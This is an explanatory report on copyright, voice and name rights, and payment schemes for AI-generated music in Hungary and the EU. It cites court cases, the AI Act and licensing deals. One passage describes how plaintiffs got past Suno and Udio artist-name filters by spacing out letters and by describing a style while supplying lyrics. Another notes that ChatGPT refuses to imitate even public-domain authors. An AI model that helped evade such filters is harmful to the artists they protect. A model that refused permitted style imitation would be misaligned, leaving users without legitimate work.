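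Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose job is to propose a solution to the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the Court not to answer the training questions because they were hypothetical, as nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He also considered that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He discussed the questions anyway and concluded that the mining exception, as a rule, allows developers to train on protected works without permission, according to the press release, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

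Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, first finds that developers reproduce protected works when they train a language model, so they need an exception. He then concludes that the wording, context and purpose of the mining exception all allow it to cover training, and that the "three-step test" does not require a different reading. This test applies to all exceptions in EU copyright law. An exception must be limited to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder's interests.

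Rights holders' best legal argument rests on the last two parts of the test. If generated songs replace human ones, or if developers would otherwise buy licences, free training arguably conflicts with normal exploitation. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* argues that applying the mining exception to generative uses is incompatible with the test, and treats the replacement of original works as relevant. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that the exceptions don't cover some AI development even before the test is applied.

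According to Schrepel, Szpunar accepts that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. But Szpunar also holds that copyright does not protect anyone against competition as such, and that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs. Schrepel, who read the opinion from the standpoint of competition economics, counted 34 points that make claims about the market and found that 18 cite no source.

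The argument about transaction costs is weaker for music than for news. A developer would have to negotiate with thousands of companies to license thousands of small websites, but songwriters already have collecting societies to avoid this problem. A developer would still need separate agreements for performances and recordings, but that means a few dozen negotiations in Europe instead of millions.

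Headlines overstate the weight of Szpunar's opinion. It does not bind the Court's judges, who have only begun their deliberations, and he warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional and that he might refine them in later cases. The European Copyright Society, a group of independent scholars, had also urged the Court to be cautious. If the judges follow his advice completely, they will declare the training questions inadmissible and leave the law on training unsettled. If they answer the questions, their interpretation will bind courts in every member state, and Hungarian judges will have to read section 35/A in light of it.

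### Lyrics that stay in the model

Even a broad mining exception may not cover material that a model memorises during training. At the hearing in the Like Company case, Hong reported for Courthouse News, a judge asked Google's lawyers whether they acknowledged the risk that models memorise text. One of them replied that this could not be completely ruled out with a statistical system, but that there was no evidence it had happened with the articles in dispute.

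GEMA had such evidence when it sued OpenAI in Munich. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Helene Fischer's hit "Atemlos durch die Nacht". ChatGPT produced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models do not store particular texts and only reflect what they have learned from the training data as a whole. It also argued that users are responsible for the output because they write the requests.

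On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided largely in GEMA's favour. It compared the lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and ruled out coincidence because the texts were too long and complex. The judges reasoned that the model must contain the lyrics, since a simple request could bring them back, and that a work stored as numerical values is still a copy. They accepted that the mining exception can cover the copies a developer makes to prepare a training dataset, but held that it does not cover lyrics that remain in the finished model, because keeping a text is not analysing it. They also held OpenAI responsible for the output. The judgment was open to appeal.

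Rights holders celebrated the ruling, but it gives songwriters less than the manifesto asks for. Under the exception, a company could still train on the same lyrics without permission if it prevented its model from memorising them and nobody had validly opted out.

Courts in other countries may also see this differently. A week before the Munich decision, the High Court in London ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs in its training data, because the model did not store them. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to look at what a model can do. On their reading of US law, a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under that test, lyrics that appear after a simple request would probably count as a copy, but a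 song that only a specialist could recover after thousands of attempts probably would not. Lemley and Cooper find this result unsatisfactory as policy.

GEMA's second case is closer to the manifesto's subject. In January 2025 it sued Suno, also in Munich, claiming that the service had produced audio closely resembling songs such as Alphaville's "Forever Young" and Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". The court heard the parties on 26 January 2026. Similarity is harder to judge in music than in lyrics, which can be compared word by word. A generator may change a tune's key, tempo and a few of its notes, and many pop songs already share the same chords.

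The Suno case also shows why it matters whether a model contains copies of songs. Copyright is territorial, so a European right normally does not cover copying on a server in the United States, where American judges apply the "fair use" rule. But if a model contains copies, or produces them for users in Munich or Budapest, European courts can rule on those copies wherever the developer trained the model. Szpunar devotes a separate part of his opinion to training outside the EU.

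### What the AI Act adds

The EU AI Act is supposed to make the existing opt-out work, but it does not create a right to refuse training. Article 53 requires companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes using state-of-the-art technology to find and respect opt-outs. They must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. According to the preamble, the copyright policy should apply wherever the training took place, an attempt to get around the territorial limits of copyright.

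It is uncertain whether a music generator counts as a general-purpose model. The criteria in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 are how much computing power went into the model and whether it can generate language, or images or video from text. Instrumental music is not on that list. A generator that sings lyrics does produce language in a sense, and Suno's critics could argue that this is enough, but the Commission clearly had other products in mind.

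The summary of training data also contains less than musicians would like. The Commission's template requires large developers to name the top 10 per cent, by amount of content, of the internet domains from which they collected material, but not to list individual works. A songwriter might learn from the summary that a developer had used a certain video site, but not whether it had used a particular song there. The EU intended the summary to be broad in scope rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets.

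In July 2025 a large coalition of authors', performers' and other rights holders' organisations called the Commission's measures a missed opportunity. Their complaint is understandable, because an individual songwriter needs to know about a use before objecting to it or asking for payment. Developers can reply that listing every work in a dataset of many millions would be expensive. The list would also often be inaccurate, because files from the internet seldom include reliable information about who wrote the song.

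### Presuming that a developer used the work

A lack of information about training data can weaken a lawsuit. Like Company could not prove that Google had trained on its articles, and this was one of Szpunar's two reasons for calling the training questions hypothetical. GEMA succeeded against OpenAI because the chatbot reproduced the lyrics almost unchanged, but most songs in a training dataset leave no such trace.

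Some politicians therefore want to shift the burden of proof to developers. Under a presumption of use, a songwriter would not need to prove that a developer had copied a particular song. Depending on the version, the songwriter would only need to show signs of use, or that the developer had failed to disclose its sources. The developer would then have to prove that it had not used the song, for instance with records of what its programs collected. In a 2025 draft report, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed a presumption for developers who fail to meet their transparency duties. French senators introduced a bill on a similar presumption that December.

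The European Parliament voted on AI and copyright on 10 March 2026. Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026) described the result as a call for new rules to protect creative works from AI training. Such a resolution puts pressure on the Commission, which can propose EU laws, but creates no duties for developers. Schlinger (2026), in *GESAC und Holzmüller werten EU-Rats-Vorstoß als „wichtiges Signal“ in Sachen KI-Regulierung*, reports that ministers from national governments also discussed copyright and AI in Brussels on 20 November. GESAC, the association of European authors' societies, and GEMA's head both welcomed this as an important signal.

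A presumption of use would not by itself require developers to get permission before training. A developer could admit that it had trained on a song and still rely on the mining exception if the songwriter had not opted out. The presumption would mainly help people who did opt out and suspect that a developer ignored them. The main objection for developers is that it is hard to prove they did not use a song, particularly for small companies that bought or downloaded a dataset and kept poor records. This objection is less convincing for models trained after such a law takes effect, because companies that know the rule in advance can keep better records.

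### Should developers have to ask first?

In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by the AI developer Meta, Biga (2026) argues against requiring prior consent. His first argument is that a country that makes local material too difficult or risky to use loses the chance to develop models that understand its own language and traditions. This applies more to Hungary than to Germany or France. An American company can find plenty of English-language songs to train on, and it may leave out Hungarian ones if they require months of negotiation. Its generator would then write clumsy Hungarian lyrics, leaving Hungarian advertisers and amateur musicians with a worse tool, though some of the manifesto's signatories would probably welcome that.

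Biga also argues that licensing every work would be a major barrier, whereas an opt-out lets AI companies work and creators keep control. He admits that an opt-out requires clear criteria and standard, machine-readable reservations. Musicians don't have those at present, since most of their work appears on other companies' websites. His case for the opt-out therefore depends on a system that still has to be built.

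His third argument is that copyright still protects creators at the output stage, when somebody generates a song that copies theirs. This is true, but most of the harm that Hungarian musicians fear doesn't involve copied songs. If an advertising agency uses a generator instead of hiring a composer, the music it gets need not copy any existing song, so output-stage protection would not apply. For copyright to give musicians any say over that kind of competition, it must apply at the training stage.

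Rights holders say they do not oppose AI development. CISAC's *Artificial Intelligence & Creativity* (2025) argues that a market for human work can coexist with innovation, and that AI will develop more ethically and sustainably if creators benefit fully from the use of their works. In June 2026 CISAC issued the Paris Commitment, a declaration for creators to sign that asks policymakers and the industry to protect human creativity (Complete Music Update, *CISAC sets out objectives for protecting human creativity*, 2026). Labels and some societies have begun to sign licences with AI companies, so seeking permission first is at least possible for developers with money.

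Biga acknowledges more openly than most participants that easier access to training data means smaller direct benefits for the owners of that data, and that no set of rules can give both sides the maximum. The size of this trade-off in music is unknown because forecasts of lost royalties are uncertain and nobody has measured how much worse a music generator would be without Hungarian songs.

Prior consent might also be less personal than the manifesto suggests, because in practice developers would ask Artisjus and EJI. If Hungary extended an Artisjus training licence as it does some of the society's existing licences, it would also cover songwriters who never joined, unless they opted out. Developers would then have to ask and pay, which they don't have to do now, but a songwriter who wanted no generator to learn from her work would still have to file an objection.

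## Can the law stop a generator from imitating a named artist?

The manifesto's second demand is that generators should not imitate named artists without permission. It deals with what generators produce, because keeping a songwriter's songs out of every training dataset may not stop a generator from sounding like her. The generator can learn a similar style from musicians she influenced. Hungarian law already protects an artist's name and very probably an artist's voice, but it does not protect style. Neither would the best-known proposals from Denmark and the United States.

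### Melody, voice, name and style

"Imitation" can mean at least four things, and different rules apply to each.

The law can deal most easily with a copied melody or lyric, because copyright covers both. If a generator returned the chorus of a Lovasi song in a new arrangement, Lovasi could object whether or not the user had typed his name. GEMA's lawsuit against Suno is about this kind of copying.

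Cloning a voice is different, because a voice is not a work. The software learns a singer's timbre and pronunciation from recordings and applies them to new words and notes. The singer's neighbouring right covers a particular performance and copies of it, but a clone singing a new song doesn't copy any performance. According to GBH's *AI generated music is here to stay* (2025), Spotify and other platforms removed a song with cloned voices of Drake and The Weeknd in 2023 after Universal Music Group invoked copyright. The track reportedly also contained a sample of a producer's spoken signature, which a label can own, unlike the sound of Drake's voice.

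Personality rights, trade mark law and competition law cover the use of an artist's name. The Hungarian Civil Code treats using another person's name without permission as a violation of that person's rights. A band can also register its name as a trade mark. Hungary's Competition Act forbids businesses to sell goods under a name by which buyers recognise a competitor's goods.

Nobody owns a musical style, or musical knowledge in general. The Hungarian Copyright Act excludes ideas, principles and methods from protection, as do the laws of most other countries. Copyright covers the particular notes and words a songwriter uses to express an idea. If it also covered style, whoever first combined folk melodies with electric guitars could have charged every later band that did so, and Bródy's own band, Illés, could not have learned from the Beatles.

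Generators weaken one assumption behind this rule. Writing convincingly in another songwriter's style used to take talent and months of listening, which limited how much people did it, but a generator can do it in seconds. But a property right in style would restrict human musicians too unless legislators applied it only to machines, and courts would have to decide where one songwriter's style ends and a genre begins.

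This problem applies to the manifesto because its demand also covers songwriters. Máté Hollós, for example, writes music for other people to play, so a generator could not imitate him by cloning his voice. If it did not copy his notes or use his name either, it could imitate only his style. For composers like Hollós, the demand would either add little to existing law or create a right that copyright has never provided.

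### Two albums by a band that no longer exists

The Kistehén case shows the limits of existing rights. According to Népszava, the two albums released under the name of László Kollár-Klemencz's disbanded band bore only traces of its distinctive style. That description doesn't suggest that the uploader copied a Kistehén song, so copyright would probably not help. A claim based on a cloned voice would also be weak if listeners couldn't recognise the singer.

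That leaves the name, which is not simple to protect either. The Civil Code's right to a name primarily protects people, and *Kistehén*, which means "little cow", is not a person's name. A band that was never a company or an association has no legal personality, so its former members would have to sue as individuals. Their best argument may be damage to their reputation. The Code forbids spreading false and injurious statements of fact about a person, and releasing an album under the band's name amounts to stating that its members made it. A judge would have to agree that crediting the musicians with two poor albums injures them. The members could also use competition law if their old recordings are still on sale, and trade mark law if somebody registered the name.

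If the members won, the court could declare the infringement, order the uploader to stop, require a public statement and make the uploader hand over any profit. None of these remedies depends on fault. The members could also ask for a *sérelemdíj*, a sum for the violation itself. They would not have to prove a loss, but the uploader would not have to pay if he could show he was not at fault. This award would probably be worth more than the profits, since two obscure albums earn very little from streaming.

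The members would first have to find the uploader, who may be anonymous and live anywhere. In practice the quickest remedy is a complaint to the streaming service, as the American band Here We Go Magic found when it had almost the same problem. The band had released nothing since 2015 when an AI-generated song that sounded nothing like it appeared on its pages in October 2025, according to Michigan Public's *Your favorite band has a new single?* (2025). Tidal removed the song, and Spotify promised to after a reporter asked about it.

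Luke Temple, the band's singer, thought the scammers chose a dormant group because its members might not be checking. The same thing had happened to the defunct band Uncle Tupelo and to the country singer Blaze Foley, who died in 1989, and Kistehén fits this pattern.

Complaints work less well when nobody notices the fake. In December 2025 Spotify removed an AI-generated imitation of the Australian band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard that had been available for weeks. The real band had left the service in protest. Engadget's *An AI copycat of King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard went unnoticed* (2025) reported that Spotify said it had paid no royalties for the streams. An uploader who has earned nothing has no profit to surrender, so in such a case a court order would give the musicians little beyond the removal they already had.

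These fakes get through because most musicians upload to Spotify through distributors such as DistroKid and TuneCore, which often pass songs on without checking who sent them. Maiberg (2026), in *I Hijacked a Real Artist's Spotify with AI Music*, tested this weakness with a song Udio made from a simple request. On 10 September 2026 the song appeared as a new single on the official Spotify page of Lathe of Heaven, a Brooklyn punk band that knew nothing about it. It also reached the band's pages on Apple Music, Tidal and Amazon Music, though the singer's voice, the music and the cover were all unlike the band's own.

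This experiment exposes a gap in the manifesto. The signatories want to stop generators from imitating named artists, but Udio had not audibly imitated Lathe of Heaven. The false name was added at upload. A generator that complied fully with the manifesto could still have produced that single, and probably most of the two Kistehén albums. Distributors could prevent such cases by asking the artist to confirm each release before it goes out. Spotify has introduced a tool that lets artists report wrongly attributed releases before they appear, but artists must keep watch for them, and members of a disbanded group have little reason to.

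### Does the right to a recorded voice cover a clone?

Section 2:48 of the Hungarian Civil Code requires a person's consent to make or use their likeness or a recording of their voice, except in recordings of crowds and of appearances in public life. The legislators were thinking of microphones and cameras, and a cloned voice is not a recording of anybody.

One way a singer could respond to a clone of her voice is to argue that the developer used her recordings for a purpose she never agreed to. But she did consent to being recorded when she made her albums, and she may have signed broad rights over to a label, so the outcome could depend on how a judge reads an old contract. She would also have to show which recordings the developer used, which is already a problem for songwriters who suspect a developer of training on their work.

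The other argument is that if listeners recognise a singer in a song she never sang, the harm is the same as if somebody had misused a recording of her. The list of personality rights in Hungary's Civil Code is not closed, and a general clause obliges everyone to respect them. A judge could therefore protect a singer against voice cloning without waiting for Parliament to pass a new law.

Courts outside Hungary have allowed performers to bring claims over imitations of their voices. In 1988 an American appeal court allowed Bette Midler to sue Ford after its agency hired one of her former backing singers to sound like her in an advertisement. In August 2025 a Berlin court ruled for a well-known dubbing actor after a YouTube channel used an AI voice very like his. The court treated the imitation as an interference with his personality rights and awarded him roughly what a licence would have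 cost. Neither decision binds a Hungarian court, but German law on personality rights is close enough to Hungarian law to make the Berlin ruling useful to cite.

The protection would cover only recognisable voices. Joe Rudán could object to a clone that his fans took for him, but not to every high, powerful heavy metal voice. The protection would also apply one case at a time, after a song came out, and mainly against the person who published it. The signatories want a duty that applies to the generator in advance. An amendment that added digitally imitated voices to section 2:48 would remove the doubt about whether clones are covered, but would not create such a duty by itself.

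### The planned bill on manipulative AI content

In June 2026 the Hungarian government announced a bill that might affect cloned voices. *Törvény büntetné itthon a problémás AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that the legislative programme for the autumn session scheduled it for November. According to its working title, the bill would regulate and prohibit making and publishing AI content that is manipulative or otherwise offensive or hurtful. The government planned to add it to existing criminal law, criminal procedure and the rules on petty offences. The programme came out more than three months before the manifesto, so the bill was not a response to the musicians.

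The programme gave the bill's aim but not its definitions, and whether the bill would cover a cloned singing voice depends on the word "manipulative". A fake Vera Tóth single passed off as real could well count, because it deceives her listeners. The same song, openly labelled as AI-generated, would be an offence only if its content was hurtful in some other way. The musicians want generators to need permission even when the audience knows what it is hearing.

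Since 2013 Hungary's Criminal Code has punished people who make or publish a false sound or video recording in order to damage somebody's honour. The offence does not depend on the technology, so it could cover a cloned voice, but the prosecutor has to prove the purpose. Whoever uploaded the Kistehén albums probably wanted streaming income and may not have cared about the members' honour. If the new bill required a similar intention, it would not cover most musical fakes.

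Criminal law is also poorly suited to what the signatories want. It punishes offenders but does not give an artist the power to license her voice to one service and refuse another. The police are unlikely to spend much time tracing a foreign uploader who has earned a few thousand forints. Judging by its title, the bill also targets people who make and publish content rather than the companies that run generators, which are the manifesto's concern.

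### Denmark and the United States

Denmark and the United States have tried another approach, a civil right that lets people control digital imitations of themselves. In the summer of 2025, the Danish government published a draft that would add this right to the Copyright Act. Under the draft, nobody could make a realistic digital imitation of another person's appearance or voice available to the public without that person's consent. A separate provision would protect performers against digital imitations of their performances.

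The American bill is the NO FAKES Act, which senators introduced in 2024 and reintroduced in revised form in April 2025. It would create a federal right against unapproved digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness, but both chambers of Congress have to pass it first. Complete Music Update's *NO FAKES Act will make likeness and voice rights non-assignable* describes restrictions that artist groups would welcome. Living artists could not transfer the right, and licences could last only for a limited time. Without such limits, a label could make a 19-year-old singer sign away her voice permanently as a condition of her first contract.

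| | Hungarian Civil Code | Danish draft of 2025 | NO FAKES Act, 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice | Probably covered, but not mentioned | Covered if realistic | Covered if highly realistic |
| Musical style | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| After death | Relatives can sue to protect the person's memory | 50 years | Up to 70 years, on conditions |
| Parody | Courts weigh it against free expression | Exception | Exception |

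Hungarian law is not as far behind these proposals as the manifesto's urgent tone might suggest. A Hungarian singer can already go to court over a fake, while most Americans depend on the law of their state. Tennessee, for example, extended its protection to voices in 2024. The newer texts offer more certainty. A singer who can cite a sentence about digital imitations of voices is more likely to get a cautious platform to remove a fake quickly than one who relies on a general clause.

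The American bill would, however, do little about general music generators. Under the 2025 version, a company is liable for offering a tool only if the tool is primarily designed to produce unauthorised replicas of particular people. A website that sells a "Drake voice" would be covered, but Suno could argue that its service is designed to make songs of every kind. The Danish draft mainly restricts the publication of imitations. Both would give the signatories rights against uploaders and platforms, but only limited rights against the services named most often in the debate.

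### What AI companies already block

Some AI companies refuse requests to imitate named artists, although no law clearly requires them to. In July 2026, users noticed that ChatGPT had stopped writing in the style of famous authors. When asked for an opening scene in the style of Stephen King, it declined to imitate his distinctive voice closely and offered an original scene full of "small-town dread" instead, according to Ars Technica tests cited in *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026). *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* (Moon, 2026) reported that the refusals cover dead authors as well as living ones.

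Euronews' *Szerzői jogi győzelem* (2026) told Hungarian readers that ChatGPT's refusal to imitate authors such as Hemingway was a copyright victory. This is misleading, because copyright does not protect a writing style such as Hemingway's short sentences. Park's *ChatGPT Now Refuses to Copy Famous Authors' Writing Styles* (2026) lists Jane Austen among the blocked authors, though she died in 1817 and anyone may copy even her novels. OpenAI gave no formal explanation, but it was defending several lawsuits by authors at the time, and a chatbot that offered to write like a plaintiff could have hurt its defense. OpenAI could reverse the policy at any time.

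The change shows that a company can do roughly what the manifesto asks, at least for names that users type. But this may achieve little, because users can describe the effect they want without using the name. Park found that requests for King-like pacing and a sense of dread still seemed to work.

Music generators have had the same difficulty for longer. Suno's chief executive said in 2024 that the service did not accept requests that referred to specific artists. The record companies that sued Suno and Udio that year got around such filters easily. In one request to Udio, they put spaces between the letters of Mariah Carey's name. In another, to Suno, they described 1950s rock and roll, supplied the lyrics of "Johnny B. Goode" and got a song much like Chuck Berry's.

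A name filter would be especially error-prone in Hungarian. To protect all the signatories, it would have to block "Attila Szabó", a name many Hungarians share. A parent who asked for a nursery rhyme about a little cow (*kis tehén*) might be refused because the words match the name of Kollár-Klemencz's band. Developers could reduce such errors by checking the whole request, but they would have to do this for thousands of artists whom few people outside Hungary know.

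A better safeguard would examine the finished song. Software can convert a singing voice into numbers and measure how close it is to the voices of artists who have registered theirs. The developer has to choose a threshold that lets few good clones through without rejecting too many songs that merely resemble a registered singer, including those by users who have uploaded their own similar voices. This method could protect performers reasonably well, but it wouldn't help lyricists, because there is no agreed measure of how close a text may come to Bródy's way of writing before it counts as imitation.

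### Parody, tribute and influence

Any ban on imitating artists could also cover kinds of imitation that most musicians want to keep. Satirists imitate singers to mock them, tribute bands imitate them out of affection, and nearly every young songwriter begins by sounding like somebody else. Read strictly, the manifesto would forbid a comedian from using a generator to imitate a pop star in a sketch without the star's consent, which few stars would give if the sketch mocked them.

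The Danish and American drafters address this partly by limiting what they protect. Their texts cover realistic imitations of identifiable people but not style, so a band could still sound like Quimby. They also cover only digital imitations, so impressionists and tribute singers could still use their own voices. Both drafts make exceptions for parody and satire, though the Danish exception does not apply to disinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or interests.

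EU copyright law has an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche, which Hungary wrote into its Copyright Act in 2021. The exception is a defence against claims over copied works, so it would not settle a claim over a cloned voice. In that case, a Hungarian judge would have to weigh the singer's personality rights against freedom of expression. A new Hungarian law on imitation would need its own exception for these uses.

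Exceptions are less reliable in practice than they look in a statute. A streaming service that receives a complaint about a satirical song has to decide quickly. It gains almost nothing by keeping the song and risks a lawsuit if it guesses wrong, so it will often take the song down. The comedian can appeal, but restoring a topical song six weeks later is not much use.

Tributes are harder to draft rules for than parodies. Suppose fans of a dead singer use a clone of his voice to perform his unrecorded lyrics and label the album clearly. They deceive nobody and mock nobody, so neither exception would obviously help them, and they would need the family's consent. Requiring consent seems right for a commercial release, since the singer can no longer say what he would have wanted. It is harder to justify when a few friends make a recording for a memorial evening, and the Danish draft avoids that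 problem by covering only imitations made available to the public.

The Artisjus AI Manifesto could meet most of these objections by narrowing its demand to realistic imitations of a recognisable voice and false uses of a name, with an exception for parody. Such a law would be fairly easy to defend and would help performers most. Songwriters would gain less, because a company could still ask a generator for a song "in the manner of" a particular songwriter, get something usable and owe that songwriter nothing.

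## How could songwriters and performers be paid for AI-generated music?

The signatories' third demand is that the lawful use of AI-generated music should provide a fair system of income for songwriters and performers too. They don't suggest who should pay, how much, or how to divide the money. Artisjus and EJI can't simply extend their present charges, because those depend on there being a human author or performer whom the user has to pay.

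### Music without an author

EU copyright protects a song only if it is the author's own intellectual creation, meaning that a person made free and creative choices that show in the result. The Hungarian Copyright Act sets a similar test. Someone who asks a generator for a sad song about Lake Balaton in the rain chooses the subject and mood, but the software determines the notes, chords and sounds. A Prague court used similar reasoning in 2023 when it refused copyright protection for a picture that an image generator had made from a user's request.

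Nobody can charge a songwriter's royalty for a song that has no author. SZTNH's *Felhívás* (2025), the official notice of Artisjus's proposed 2026 charges for shops and similar businesses, describes the charges as payment for permission to perform literary and musical works in public. A shop that plays only generated songs can argue that it performs no such works and owes Artisjus nothing, unless the songs copy existing ones. If nobody sang or played on the recordings, there is no performer to pay through EJI either.

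The producer's right may still apply to AI-generated music, because international treaties give it to whoever first records sounds and require neither creativity nor a human performance. A person who generates a song might therefore claim to be its producer, although the law on this is unsettled. If the claim succeeded, a radio station that played the song could owe money to that person but nothing to any songwriter or singer.

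In *Az AI és a szerzői jogi kihívás*, Grad-Gyenge and Tomasovszky examine whether copyright law can still protect people who do individual, original creative work against the products of machines, or whether it needs new concepts. The law would probably need a new concept to pay songwriters for music that none of them wrote.

### Songs made partly with AI

Many musicians use generators for only part of a song, and copyright covers the part they write themselves. If a lyricist sets her own words to a generated tune, she earns royalties on the words, but anybody may reuse the tune. If she hums a melody and lets the software arrange it, copyright protects the melody. Generating 40 versions and picking the best gives her a weaker claim, which she can strengthen by rewriting the chorus. EU law sets no minimum percentage of human work.

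SZTNH (2024) published a journal issue on AI with separate articles on the role of the prompt and on later human work on generated content. The later work is usually the better basis for a copyright claim, because the person doing it chooses the final notes. The US Copyright Office similarly concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not give users enough control over the result, but that copyright can protect their own lyrics, arrangements and changes.

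Collecting societies have to turn these principles into registration rules. Sabam's *AI and music* tells members of the Belgian society that when they register a work, they should indicate whether they used AI to create it. In October 2025 the American societies ASCAP and BMI and the Canadian society SOCAN announced that they would accept songs partly generated with AI, but not songs generated entirely with AI. Artisjus's general rule, that the author is whoever contributed creatively, leads to much the same result.

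All these rules depend on members' honesty, because a society can't tell from the finished song who wrote the melody. A member who registers a generated melody as his own draws money from the same fund as every other songwriter. Part of the third demand is already in place for musicians who declare their work truthfully, because they earn ordinary royalties on whatever they contributed. The dispute is about songs to which musicians contributed only through the recordings used in training.

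### Three ways to charge

| | Who pays | On what base | Who receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiated licence | The AI company | A share of its income, often with a minimum | Rights holders who agree, directly or through a society |
| Statutory payment or levy | The AI company, whether or not it agrees | Income, subscribers or output, as the law decides | Songwriters and performers generally, through their societies |
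| Charge on use | Broadcasters, shops and other businesses | Their revenue or a fixed fee | Songwriters and performers generally, through their societies |

A country could combine these. GEMA's licence, for example, includes both a payment from the AI company and a payment for later use.

### The German and Swedish licences

GEMA introduced its licensing model in September 2024. GEMA's *Two components* sets the price at 30 per cent of a provider's net income from its generator, including subscriptions. A minimum payment, tied to the amount of music the generator produces, ensures that free services also pay. The licence applies to every provider on the German market, wherever it trained its model.

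GEMA also wants rights holders to be paid when somebody later uses a generated song on a streaming service or as background music. Under its proposal, they would receive at least as much as they would for purely human works, so a German café would not save money by switching to generated music.

GEMA justifies this second payment by arguing that generated songs contain protectable elements of the works used in training. That is easy to accept when a generator produces something close to "Forever Young", but much harder to show for a generic piano piece. If the piece contains nothing that copyright protects, copyright law doesn't require the café to pay for playing it, and GEMA would need a contract or a new law to charge it.

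Suno did not answer GEMA's repeated requests to take a licence, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court decided the case largely in GEMA's favour. The judges found that Suno's model stored protected songs and that the service gave them to users. The law firm CMS notes that Suno must stop using the works without consent, provide information and pay damages, but that the judgment is not yet final. The ruling strengthens GEMA's bargaining position, but a developer that believes the EU's text and data mining exception covers its training still has little reason to give up 30 per cent of its income voluntarily.

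GEMA also licenses a training dataset called PLAI. It is meant for tools that help musicians with tasks such as transcription and analysis, not for generators that compete with them.

CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* announced in September 2025 that the first company to use the Swedish society's licence would be Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people make covers and AI-generated songs. Songwriters are supposed to be paid both for training and for later use of the results. STIM deliberately began with a small repertoire, and RouteNote reports that the licence covers only works whose creators have explicitly agreed. Requiring consent respects the manifesto's first demand, but the licence won't provide enough music for a developer who wants millions of songs.

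Some of STIM's conditions address the Hungarian societies' concerns. STIM's *License for AI services* lets a company train a model and allow its users to send songs to streaming services, but the company must get a new licence to retrain the model. Large advertising campaigns, television, radio and film each need a separate agreement beyond the basic licence, so STIM can ask for a higher price in the markets where generated music is most likely to replace a composer. The company must also make sure that its songs don't reduce the royalties of conventional music, which a start-up would probably struggle to guarantee once thousands of users have uploaded their songs.

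The first version of the licence covers recordings from a selected catalogue as well as the songs, so the developer does not have to negotiate separately for the recordings. In later versions, the developer may have to obtain the recordings from labels.

### A levy on AI companies

Hungary already makes companies pay for music without anyone knowing which songs people used. Manufacturers and importers of phones and memory cards pay levies because buyers may copy music at home. These levies are one of Artisjus's largest sources of income. In its 2026 tariff for blank media, Artisjus offers a discount to companies that have met all their obligations and have no overdue payments, which gives them a reason to report imports accurately.

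Legal scholars have suggested applying the same idea to AI. Martin Senftleben of the University of Amsterdam proposed that providers of generative AI pay a levy because its output can replace human work. Collecting societies would use the money for social and cultural purposes. Christophe Geiger and Vincenzo Iaia would instead let developers train on protected works without permission but require them by law to pay the creators for that use.

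Under a levy, songwriters would not have to prove that a company had copied their songs, and money would also reach people who have no label or publisher to negotiate for them. But Geiger and Iaia's version would conflict with the manifesto's first demand, because songwriters would be paid but could no longer refuse to let generators learn from their work. Senftleben's version could coexist with a right to refuse. Under either version, a company that had already licensed everything it used could pay twice, unless the law let it deduct the cost of its licences.

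### A charge on playing generated music

The third option comes closest to the manifesto's wording, which concerns the lawful "use" of AI-generated music. A shop or television channel would owe the same royalty for AI-generated music as for human music, and the societies would divide the money among their members. Argentina has a similar system for music whose copyright has expired, in which users pay a fee that supports the arts.

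Such a charge would remove the saving that Tóth, Artisjus's lawyer, believes will tempt event organisers and channel directors to use AI-generated music. It would make the most difference in shops and hotels, which could otherwise try to stop paying altogether. However, it would not replace a composer's commission fee.

The charge is also the hardest of the three to justify to the people who pay it. A hairdresser who plays only generated piano music could reasonably ask why she owes money to Hungarian songwriters, none of whom wrote it. The societies could answer that the generator was trained on their members' work, but that seems more like a reason to charge the company that trained it.

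### What the record companies have agreed

The large record companies have chosen private licences, mostly in lawsuit settlements. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025. According to Bloomberg's *Universal Music Settles Lawsuit With AI Startup Udio* (2025), Udio agreed to launch a subscription service trained on licensed music, where fans could customise and share songs. Warner settled with Udio in November and with Suno a few days later. Udio's licensed service was still forthcoming in late July 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*.

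Suno launched its v6 models on 9 September 2026 and retired the earlier ones. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reports that Suno trained the new models from scratch on music licensed from its partners and on data about which songs users preferred. The partners are Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe, which owns TuneCore. Constantin's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026) notes that Suno did not disclose which catalogues it used or how much music they contained.

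Universal has not licensed Suno. Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with “music industry partners”* (2026) suggests that the reason is the difference between what Suno and Udio let users do. Udio promised to replace its general song generator with a closed service, where fans can remix tracks by participating artists but can't download the results. Suno wants to offer such remixes and keep its general generator. Universal's September 2026 agreement with another AI company, ElevenLabs (2026), also covers remixes of music by participating artists.

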